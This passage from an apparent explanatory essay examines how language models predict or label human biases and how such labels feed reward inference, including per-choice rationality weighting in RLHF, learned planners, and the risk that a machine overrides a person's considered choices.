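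The most direct recent evidence about predicting people's biases is evidence against the 2025 finding. In *Predicting Biased Human Decision-Making with Large Language Models in Conversational Settings*, Pilli and Nallur (2026) had 1,648 people talk to a chatbot and then face a classic decision problem. Some had an easy conversation, and others had a demanding one that required them to compare and memorize details. The researchers then gave models each person's transcript and demographic details and asked them to answer as that person.

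The table shows the strength of four biases as Cohen's h, which measures how far a bias shifts people's choices. If the share of people choosing an option rises from 50% to 72%, h is about 0.46. If it rises from 1% to 99%, h is about 2.7. In each cell, the first number is for the easy conversation and the second is for the demanding one.

| What might sway the choice | People | GPT-4.1, plain prompt | GPT-4.1, told to be biased |
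|---|---|---|---|
| Describing the same risky plans differently | 0.21, 0.73 | 1.77, 2.45 | 0.69, 0.81 |
| Mentioning the environment in a choice of transport | 0.23, 0.57 | 2.22, 1.98 | 0.35, 0.74 |
| Presenting one job as the person's current job | 0.46, 0.58 | 2.78, 2.77 | 2.19, 2.63 |
| Presenting one investment as the current one | 0.08, 0.04 | 0.15, 0.01 | 2.77, 2.76 |

With the plain prompt, GPT-4.1 exaggerated three of these biases instead of assuming that people were rational. Part of the exaggeration may come from the settings, which made the model give its most likely answer every time. If 72% of people would keep their current job, a model that predicts the most likely choice for each person will predict that 100% keep it. Telling the model to be biased brought its answers closer to people's on the first two problems, but created a huge bias in the investment problem, where people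 had shown none.

The models also failed to track mental load reliably. The demanding conversation made people more susceptible to the environmental message, but GPT-4.1 with the plain prompt predicted a weaker effect. Across the study's six problems, the changes GPT-5 predicted with this prompt correlated at −0.77 with the changes in people, so it tended to get the direction wrong. This figure is uncertain because it is based on only six problems. Replacing what participants had said with random text hardly changed the accuracy of the predictions, which suggests the models were predicting a typical person and making little use of the individual's words.

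A model may also reach the same choice as a person for a different reason. Sun, Shleifer and Belinkov (2026), in *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?*, asked 12 models to choose between standard and premium products, such as two jars of jam. They added cues that made the purchase seem like either a treat or a routine errand. Every model chose the premium product more often when it was a treat, as people do. According to the theory of human choice they used, a treat makes people care more about quality and less about price. Only 26% of the combinations of model and cue showed both changes. The study compared the models with this theory rather than with people making the same choices, but the result is still a reason to doubt a model's account of why someone chose as they did, even when the model predicts the choice correctly.

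*BehaviorBench* (Huang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) found another skew in more recent models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. The leading general-purpose models' predictions of people's moves in economic games, personality scores and survey answers varied only 53% to 70% as much as the real data. Some of this gap is harmless, since good guesses about individuals vary less than the individuals do. But a model that underestimates how much people differ will give unusual tastes too low a probability, and may then label them as mistakes.

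The 2025 finding therefore probably still holds when a model reasons about gambles with stated odds and payoffs. It does not hold in general, because models can predict too much bias on familiar textbook problems. An investigator cannot know in advance whether a model will overestimate or underestimate people's rationality when it labels everyday actions.

### Checks that reveal the skew

An investigator can change one detail of a description at a time and see whether the label changes as it should. The table shows this test for the car rental. The last two columns show extreme cases, and a real model may fall between them.

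| Description | Label the facts support | Model that assumes people choose well | Model that uses expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| He buys the cover, with no information about why | Cannot tell | Preference | Mistake |
| He declines it, with no information about why | Cannot tell | Preference | Preference |
| He buys it only because he thinks he is liable for the whole car | Mistake | Preference | Mistake |
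| He buys it knowing the odds, and still wants it after hearing the case against it | Preference | Preference | Mistake |
| He declines it only because he wrongly thinks his credit card covers damage | Mistake | Preference | Preference |

Swapping the chosen option, as in the first two rows, shows whether the model is judging the option or the evidence. The last row is an important test because declining the cover is the better choice on average, so a model that uses expected value will miss the mistake even though the description states the misunderstanding outright.

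Haste is weaker evidence of a mistake than a misunderstanding is. If the description adds that the man had ten minutes to catch a ferry, the probability of a mistake should rise only a little, because hurried people misread things more often but also buy things they want. If the probability doesn't change, the model may not be accounting for time pressure, as the results on mental load would suggest.

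An investigator can test whether the model relies on expected value by varying the price. The cover returns €20 on average, so the prices could be €15, €19, €21 and €60. Hardly anyone would feel differently about paying €21 rather than €19, so if the label changes from preference to mistake between those two prices, the model is probably comparing the price with the average return.

The investigator can also vary the stakes while keeping the price at three times the average return. At a 2% risk, the man would pay €6 to avoid a €100 bill, €60 to avoid a €1,000 bill or €600 to avoid a €10,000 bill. A €10,000 bill could ruin someone with few savings, so a desire for protection is a more plausible reason for paying €600 than for paying €6. A model that assigns the same probability of a mistake at all three levels fails to account for what the loss would mean to the person.

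These checks show how a model responds to particular details, but not how often it errs in practice. To measure that, the investigator needs actions labeled by the people who took them, and should count the errors in each direction separately. In this invented example, people take back 30 of 100 actions and stand by the other 70.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Mistakes labelled "preference" | 18 of 30 | 4 of 30 |
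| Preferences labelled "mistake" | 2 of 70 | 16 of 70 |
| Correct labels | 80 | 80 |

Both models are right 80% of the time. A machine that relied on model A would learn 18 preferences that people do not have, while one that relied on model B would override 16 choices that people wanted to make.

Model B may be using expected value, or it may label too many actions of any kind as mistakes. To find out which, the investigator can divide the actions by whether the person took the option with the higher average payoff. If the model uses expected value, the choices it wrongly flags will mostly be those with lower average payoffs, and the mistakes it misses will mostly be those with higher ones. If it is only too strict, it will wrongly flag choices of both kinds.

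An investigator who adds an instruction to the prompt to correct a skew should test whether it works. When Bini and colleagues gave models a summary of common human biases and told them to avoid these mistakes, the share of rational answers fell by about 29%. The investigator should also run the checks on the exact model, prompt and reasoning setting that will produce the labels, since changing the reasoning setting alone raised GPT-4o's correlation with expected value from 0.28 to 0.94.

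## Using the labels to infer rewards

When a labelling model labels a choice a mistake, a machine that learns what people want from their choices can drop the choice, give it less weight, correct it, or ask the person about it. The table applies each option to the woman who paid €90 for a washing machine warranty because she misread the receipt.

| Option | What the machine learns from the purchase | What it needs | If the label is wrong and she wanted the warranty |
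|---|---|---|---|
| Drop it | Nothing | A label | It misses a preference |
| Give it less weight | A little | The probability of a mistake | It mostly misses a preference |
| Correct it | She would rather keep the €90 | What she would have done without the mistake | It learns the opposite of what she wants |
| Ask her | What she says on reflection | Some of her time | It has bothered her for nothing |

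Of the ways to use a label, correcting the choice helps most if the label is true and does the most harm if it is false. It also requires knowing the direction of the mistake. In Armstrong's chocolate auction, on the natural reading, a machine can subtract €10 from a bid that followed the number 60 and add €10 to a bid that followed 0. It could not work out which to do from the label "bias" alone.

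A mistaken choice can reveal more about a person's preferences than a sensible one. *Human irrationality* (2021) gives an example in which a person can reach either of two prizes only by risking a fall into a hole. A rational person moves away from the hole whatever the prizes are worth, so an observer can't tell which prize they prefer. An optimist takes the risk and heads for the prize they prefer. A machine that knows about the optimism can infer the preference from this mistake, but it would lose its only evidence if it discarded every mistake.

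### A separate beta for each choice

To give a choice less weight, a machine can change the rationality parameter, beta (β). In the usual model of a choice between two options with rewards r_A and r_B, the probability that the person picks A is

P(A over B) = logistic(β(r_A − r_B)), where logistic(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−x))

If A's reward is higher by 1, the person picks A 73% of the time when β is 1 and 99% of the time when β is 5. When β is 0, they pick at random, so the choice carries no information about the rewards.

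Researchers often set β to 1 for every choice. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level* (2022) found that setting β too high can badly distort the inferred reward. Fitting β to real data for each type of feedback, such as demonstrations or comparisons, gave better results, even when people erred systematically.

Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, went further and gave every single choice its own β. They work on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a common way to train chatbots. People compare two answers to the same prompt, a reward model learns from these comparisons to score answers, and further training steers the chatbot toward answers with high scores. In their method, a labelling model, which they call a judge, estimates the probability D that a bias influenced the comparison. Then

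β = logistic(k(θ − D))

The threshold θ is the value of D at which β falls to one half, and k sets how sharply it falls. The table uses k = 10 and θ = 0.5 as an illustration.

| Judged probability of bias, D | β | Pull on the rewards when they are equal |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.982 | 0.491 |
| 0.5 | 0.500 | 0.250 |
| 0.9 | 0.018 | 0.009 |

The last column shows how hard one comparison pushes the two rewards apart during training. In general, this push is β / (1 + exp(β × gap)), where the gap is the chosen option's reward minus the other's. At a gap of zero, the push is β / 2, so a trusted comparison pushes about 55 times as hard as a flagged one.

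The ratio changes during training. Once the gap is large, a trusted comparison hardly pulls, because the rewards already explain it. A flagged comparison keeps pulling weakly, and at a gap of 5 it pulls slightly harder than a trusted one in the same direction. A low β therefore slows learning from a flagged choice but doesn't block it. If no trusted choice points the other way, enough training could still turn a flagged choice into a strong preference.

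Lowering β also treats a bias as if it were random noise, so the method discounts a biased choice but doesn't correct it.

### When the judge is wrong

Suppose people compare a correct answer with a biased one four times and prefer the biased one three times. The next table shows the difference in reward that best explains these choices, using the same k and θ. A positive number means the correct answer gets the higher reward.

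| How the choices are weighted | Reward of the correct answer minus reward of the biased one |
|---|---|
| β = 1 for all four | −1.1 |
| β = 0.5 for all four | −2.2 |
| Judge is right: D is 0.9 for the three biased choices and 0.1 for the other | +3.6 |
| Judge is wrong: D is 0.1 for the three biased choices and 0.9 for the other | −5.8 |

A good judge lets one trusted choice outweigh three flagged as mistakes. But if the judge reverses the labels, the result is much worse than with no judge, because the only correct choice then has almost no weight.

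Lowering β equally for all the choices makes the wrong conclusion stronger, since someone who chooses carelessly and still picks the same option three times out of four must like it a lot. The method works only if the judge gives different scores to the two answers.

The judge has to assess the answer a person chose, not just whether the question invites a mistake. The Linda problem, for example, describes a politically active philosophy graduate and asks whether she is more likely to be a bank teller or a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement. Most people pick the second option, although it cannot be more likely than the first. Someone trained in statistics may pick the first, and that choice deserves full weight. When Horter and colleagues made β depend only on the question, their method produced correct answers 9.4% of the time, about the same as with a fixed β (9.9%), compared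 with 54.6% when β depended on the chosen answer.

### The results on simulated choices

Horter and colleagues used two sets of multiple-choice questions designed to provoke biases. CogBias supplied about 29,000 questions on 29 biases, and BRU has 205 questions on eight. The researchers kept two answers to each question, the correct or least biased one and one that shows the bias. In BRU, a language model identified the biased answer.

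They then simulated the human comparisons, with three favoring the biased answer and one favoring the correct answer for each question. They trained a small open model, Mistral 7B, on these comparisons and measured how often it answered new questions correctly.

| Model | CogBias | BRU |
|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 42.4% | about 41% |
| Trained with β = 1 for every comparison | 1.8% | about 10% |
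| Trained with β from the judge | 67.6% | 49.2% |

Other fixed values of β, and random ones, did about as badly as β = 1, as the calculation above suggests. On CogBias, the judge's weights also helped when a smaller or larger share of the simulated choices was biased. With equal numbers of biased and correct comparisons, accuracy was 82.7% with the judge's weights and 47.9% with a fixed β. With five biased comparisons for each correct one, it was 53.5% and 1.8%, respectively. On BRU, the gain over the model's accuracy before training could be due to chance, because the test had only 21 questions.

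The improvement carried over to some other settings. A second model, Qwen3 8B, improved from 45.8% to 60.0% on CogBias. The model trained on BRU did somewhat better than the original on CogBias questions about anchoring (44.3% against 37.7%). On TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods, the model trained on CogBias did about as well as the original.

The judge for CogBias was another version of Mistral 7B. It judged which of two answers was more biased, and after a correction it was right 82.2% of the time. The trained model's gains over the fixed-β model depended heavily on the judge's accuracy for each bias. They were more than 80 percentage points for the 21 biases on which the judge was over 85% accurate, but at most one point for the four on which it was less than 55% accurate.

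Horter and colleagues find it somewhat reassuring that a poor judge did not make the results worse. But the fixed-β model was right only 1.8% of the time, so the results had little room to get worse. The −5.8 in the earlier table would produce the same wrong answers as the −1.1. A poor judge could make the results visibly worse on data where most people choose well, but the experiment did not include such data.

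Horter and colleagues also added random noise to the judge's scores until its accuracy fell from 83% to 57%. The correct choice had a higher β than the biased one when the judge was right, and a lower β when it was wrong. The average difference between the two was 1.84 times as large when the judge was right as when it was wrong, and still 1.12 times as large with the most noise. So the judge tended to be less confident when it was wrong. This calculation used only the weights, though, and they did not train new models with the noisier judge.

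### What the experiment leaves open

The simulated people had no preferences for the method to discover. On every question they favored the biased answer by three to one, so only the judge, or what the model already knew, could move the model toward the correct answer. The judge alone picked the less biased answer 82.2% of the time, more often than the trained model answered correctly, although the two figures were measured on different questions. The experiment therefore shows that a judge can stop a model from learning a majority's mistakes, but not that weighting people's choices works better than ignoring them and training on the judge's own answers.

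With real preferences, a machine can't ignore a person's choices, because a language model has no information about whether a particular woman hates unexpected bills. The method would have to keep her unusual choices while discounting her mistakes. Every simulated choice that departed from the reference answer was a mistake by design, so the experiment could not measure false positives, which are unusual preferences that the person would defend but the language model labels as mistakes.

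The judge also had help that it would not have with everyday actions. For some biases, it tended to misidentify which answer was biased. Horter and colleagues used 20 labelled examples of each bias to find these cases and reversed the judge's scores for them, which turns a judge that is wrong 80% of the time into one that is right 80% of the time. To do the same for everyday actions, an investigator would need examples with known answers and would have to know which bias each action might involve, such as anchoring in a purchase. GPT-5.2 Thinking, the stronger judge that Horter and colleagues used for BRU, was right 98.0% of the time without this correction, so better models may not need it for textbook questions.

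The formula's settings also depended on the design. For CogBias, the researchers chose k = 30 and θ = 0.40 by checking which values best separated correct from biased choices. With these settings, β falls from 0.95 to 0.05 as D rises from 0.3 to 0.5, so the method comes close to dropping every choice above the threshold. For BRU, they set θ to the median of the judge's scores, which suits a dataset in which exactly half of the answers are biased. In ordinary data, half of the answers would still score above the median even if hardly any were biased.

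A more demanding test would use real comparisons that people reconsidered in the interview described earlier. The investigator could check whether the learned reward is better at predicting what people endorse than a reward learned with a fixed β, and count how many choices the judge had discounted but people defended.

### Learning the biases from behavior

Some researchers have tried to infer rewards from flawed behavior without labelling individual choices. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a student who starts a paper a month before it is due, expects it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline. If a machine accounts for people's tendency to underestimate how long tasks take, it can infer that the student wanted to finish on time. If it assumes the wrong bias, such as a weakness for immediate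 rewards, it may infer that the student enjoys writing late into the night.

Because it is hard to know which bias someone has, the researchers tried to learn the planner itself. They simulated 12 players, most with a built-in bias such as shortsightedness or overconfidence, who moved around a grid of squares with different rewards. A neural network learned how a player turned rewards into moves, and they then ran it in reverse to infer unknown rewards from moves. The table shows the share of the possible reward that an agent earned by acting on the inferred rewards, averaged over the players.

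| How the method models the player | Share of possible reward |
|---|---|
| Assumes optimal planning | 67.0% |
| Assumes optimal planning with random noise | 79.7% |
| Learns the planner from tasks with known rewards | 89.5% |
| Learns the planner and rewards together, starting from optimal planning | 86.4% |
| Learns the planner and rewards together, with no starting assumption | 2.6% |

The last row illustrates Armstrong and Mindermann's proof that behavior alone does not reveal both planner and reward. Adding one normative assumption was enough to make the method work, either that the researchers knew what the player wanted in some tasks or that the player planned fairly well.

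Learning the planner reduced performance, however, because the neural network planned only approximately. When the player was optimal, an exact calculation that assumed optimal planning earned 98.1%, while the network trained on known rewards earned 86.9%. The exact calculation also did better for all five biased players who made no random errors, even though its assumption about them was false, but it failed badly for most of the players who did make random errors. Shah and colleagues concluded that machines would need a middle ground between learning everything from data and relying on known human biases. A labelling model is one candidate, since it brings knowledge of human biases that nobody has to write down as equations.

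*Supervised Reward Inference* also uses tasks with known rewards, but its model predicts the reward directly from behavior, without learning a planner. On the same grid problems, it came close to the maximum for every type of player and matched or beat Shah's method on all of them.

The method can also infer a goal from behavior that doesn't achieve it. In one simulated task, a robot arm had to pick up an object and put it down somewhere else. In the demonstrations, the arm only reached toward the target and never picked anything up. A robot trained on the inferred rewards covered 82% of the distance to the target on average, compared with 90% for one trained on the true rewards. Robots trained to imitate the demonstrations ended up no closer to the target than they started.

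The method handled systematic errors particularly well. If a demonstrator always reaches for a point on the wrong side of the goal, the model can learn the pattern and correct for it, but random errors destroy information that the model can't recover. So bias is easier to handle than noise once some rewards are known, but harder when behavior is the only evidence.

Known rewards are hard to get for human behavior. The robot experiments typically used 1,280 tasks, each with 100 demonstrations and 10,000 situations labelled with their true reward. With 80 tasks and 100 labelled situations per task, a robot learning to pick up and place objects made almost no progress. The new behavior must also come from the same source as the training examples. A researcher who pays people to move a cursor to a target knows the reward exactly, but what this reveals about their planning may not apply to how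 they buy insurance. Actions that people have endorsed or taken back in interviews could replace the known rewards, although collecting thousands of them would be expensive.

Sometimes the order of a person's choices can replace a label. In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) study someone who is still learning what is good for them, such as a viewer who samples several genres before settling on thrillers. They assume that the person's average shortfall per choice, compared with the best option, shrinks toward zero over time. When there is only one kind of decision, a machine can then predict that the person's latest choice is the best one. Its total shortfall will exceed the person's by at most 1, where 1 is roughly the largest shortfall possible from a single choice.

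This reveals the best option but not how much better it is. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that no method can reliably recover the full reward under this assumption alone, because someone who has settled on thrillers gives no further sign of how much they like comedies. Recovery becomes possible if the person still sometimes chooses other options, in proportion to how good they seem. The approach also doesn't work for biases that practice does not correct, as with the man who drives past the pharmacy every week without learning.

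### How much a wrong model of the person can matter

Every method so far relies on a model of how people choose, and the model will always be somewhat wrong. In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) asked how far this error can move the inferred reward from the true one.

Hong and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, a tiny error in the model of human behavior can make the inferred reward very wrong. When actions can vary continuously, like the angle of a steering wheel, for any set of observed actions there could be a person who behaves almost exactly as the model assumes but whose true reward is very far from the inferred one. The proof constructs a person whose behavior departs from the model at exactly the actions the machine observed. Hong and colleagues consider this unlikely in practice.

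They also prove a reassuring result under an extra condition. If θ* stands for the numbers that define the true reward and θ′ for the inferred ones, then on average

(distance between θ′ and θ*)² ≤ (2 / c) × model error

The model error is the KL divergence between how the person behaves and how the model expects them to behave. KL divergence is a standard measure of how much two sets of probabilities differ. The number c measures how sharply choices distinguish one reward from another. If c is 0.5 and the model error is 0.02, the squared distance is at most 0.08 on average, and halving the model error halves this limit.

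The condition is roughly that once an option is rewarding enough for a person to choose it, making it more rewarding never makes them reject it. People with self-control problems can violate this condition. For example, someone who likes chocolate a little buys it, but someone who loves it may refuse to keep any in the house.

Lowering β also weakens the guarantee. In the logistic model, c is at most β²/4 if we are inferring the reward gap. The multiplier 2/c is therefore at least 8 when β is 1, and at least about 25,000 when every choice is flagged and β is 0.018, which makes the limit useless. A labelling model that flags most of a person's choices leaves too little evidence to infer much about that person.

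Hong and colleagues tested the idea with 10 people who played a game in which they tried to land a spacecraft on a pad. The players misjudged gravity and often crashed before reaching the pad. As the researchers moved their model from near-perfect play toward how these people really played, the inferred position of the pad became steadily more accurate. This supports the idea that better labels would lead to better rewards, although reaching a landing pad is a much simpler goal than most of what people want.

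The guarantee covers only the error in the reward. A machine may later act in a setting where a small error matters enormously, so Hong and colleagues could not give a general limit on how badly its actions might turn out.

### Overriding what people chose

When a labelling model discounts a choice, its judgment conflicts with what the person explicitly chose. Horter and colleagues acknowledge that this risks paternalism, and they offer two replies. First, they reinterpret choices only in situations where many years of psychological experiments have shown that people choose less rationally. Second, they argue that a chatbot should not inherit the mental shortcuts that help people decide quickly, because people may accept its advice with little questioning.

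The reply about psychological experiments is weaker than it looks. An experiment can show that people tend to err in some situation, but not that a particular person did. Horter and colleagues also mention giving losses more weight than equal gains as a bias, but researchers still disagree about how much of people's caution with gambles is a mistake. The formula also doesn't limit the method to well-studied situations, because it lowers β for any choice that the judge scores highly.

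The reply about chatbots is stronger. An annotator who gets the Linda problem wrong presumably still wants a chatbot to get it right, and discounting their answer doesn't harm them. The case is different for a machine that acts for one person based on that person's choices.

Suppose a woman has rented a car ten times and bought damage cover eight times. She knows the odds, dislikes worrying about scratches, and would defend every purchase. A judge that relies on expected value gives her eight purchases a D of 0.9 and the two refusals a D of 0.1. With k = 10 and θ = 0.5, the reward for declining the cover is 3.3 higher than the reward for buying it. The machine would decline the cover on her next trip, against a preference she has shown eight times. The same calculation let a single correct answer outweigh three biased ones, and it treats her preference the same way it treated those biases.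 She may not notice, because she isn't told that the machine has discounted her choices.

*Should Robots be Obedient?* (2017) shows that when a person is not perfectly rational, a robot that infers and acts on their preferences can always do better than one that follows their orders literally. But the robot has to infer those preferences well, and the judge in the car rental example does not.

People sometimes want machines, too, to act on the intent behind their words rather than the literal wording. Horter and colleagues cite this as the finding of their own 2026 study, *Should Robots Comply with Our Instructions or Intentions?* In *Why We Need Fallible Humans in AI Alignment*, Horter gives the example of someone who comes home and tells a robot carrying heavy groceries to "just toss it wherever". The speaker doesn't want eggs thrown across the kitchen, and would say so at once if asked.

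This finding supports correcting slips of the tongue more than it supports discounting considered choices, because people who want machines to understand their intentions may not want machines to decide which intentions are rational. In the groceries example, the speaker would agree that the words fail to express what they want, whereas the woman who buys damage cover has said exactly what she means.

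### Asking the person

Asking the person avoids most of the risk of overriding them, because the label is then used only to decide whether to ask. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) analyzes simple models of a robot whose goal is to preserve people's ability to achieve their own aims. The robot sometimes asks for confirmation before obeying a command, because the person may have given the command by mistake. It would have no reason to ask if its goal didn't allow for human mistakes.

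A question can also ask for more than a yes or no. *Distill* (2026) describes an interface for people who give instructions to a robot in a hospital. In one version of its study, participants had to get ibuprofen to a patient and an X-ray file to a doctor, and could click on individual actions to mark what mattered most to them. An interface like this could separate the goals in an instruction from the steps that are only one way to reach them.

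In the invented results of the phone app study, people stood by 185 of the 341 actions that the model labelled as mistakes. If the machine asked about all 341 instead of discarding them, it could keep the 185 and still learn that the other 156 were mistakes. It would miss another 144 mistakes that the model never flagged. The machine could find some of these by occasionally asking about unflagged actions, which would also help hide which actions the model had flagged.

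The machine should ask a question when the expected loss from not asking is greater than the burden of answering. Suppose a renter bought the €60 cover on an earlier trip, for reasons the machine does not know. The calculation that allowed for mistakes gave a 44% chance that such a buyer did not dread surprise bills. Buying the cover again for someone who doesn't want it wastes €40 on average, so the expected loss is about €18. If answering a short question takes the equivalent of €1 in time and annoyance, the machine should ask. For a bag of rice that costs 40 cents too much, the expected loss is less than €1, so the machine should just buy the cheaper bag.
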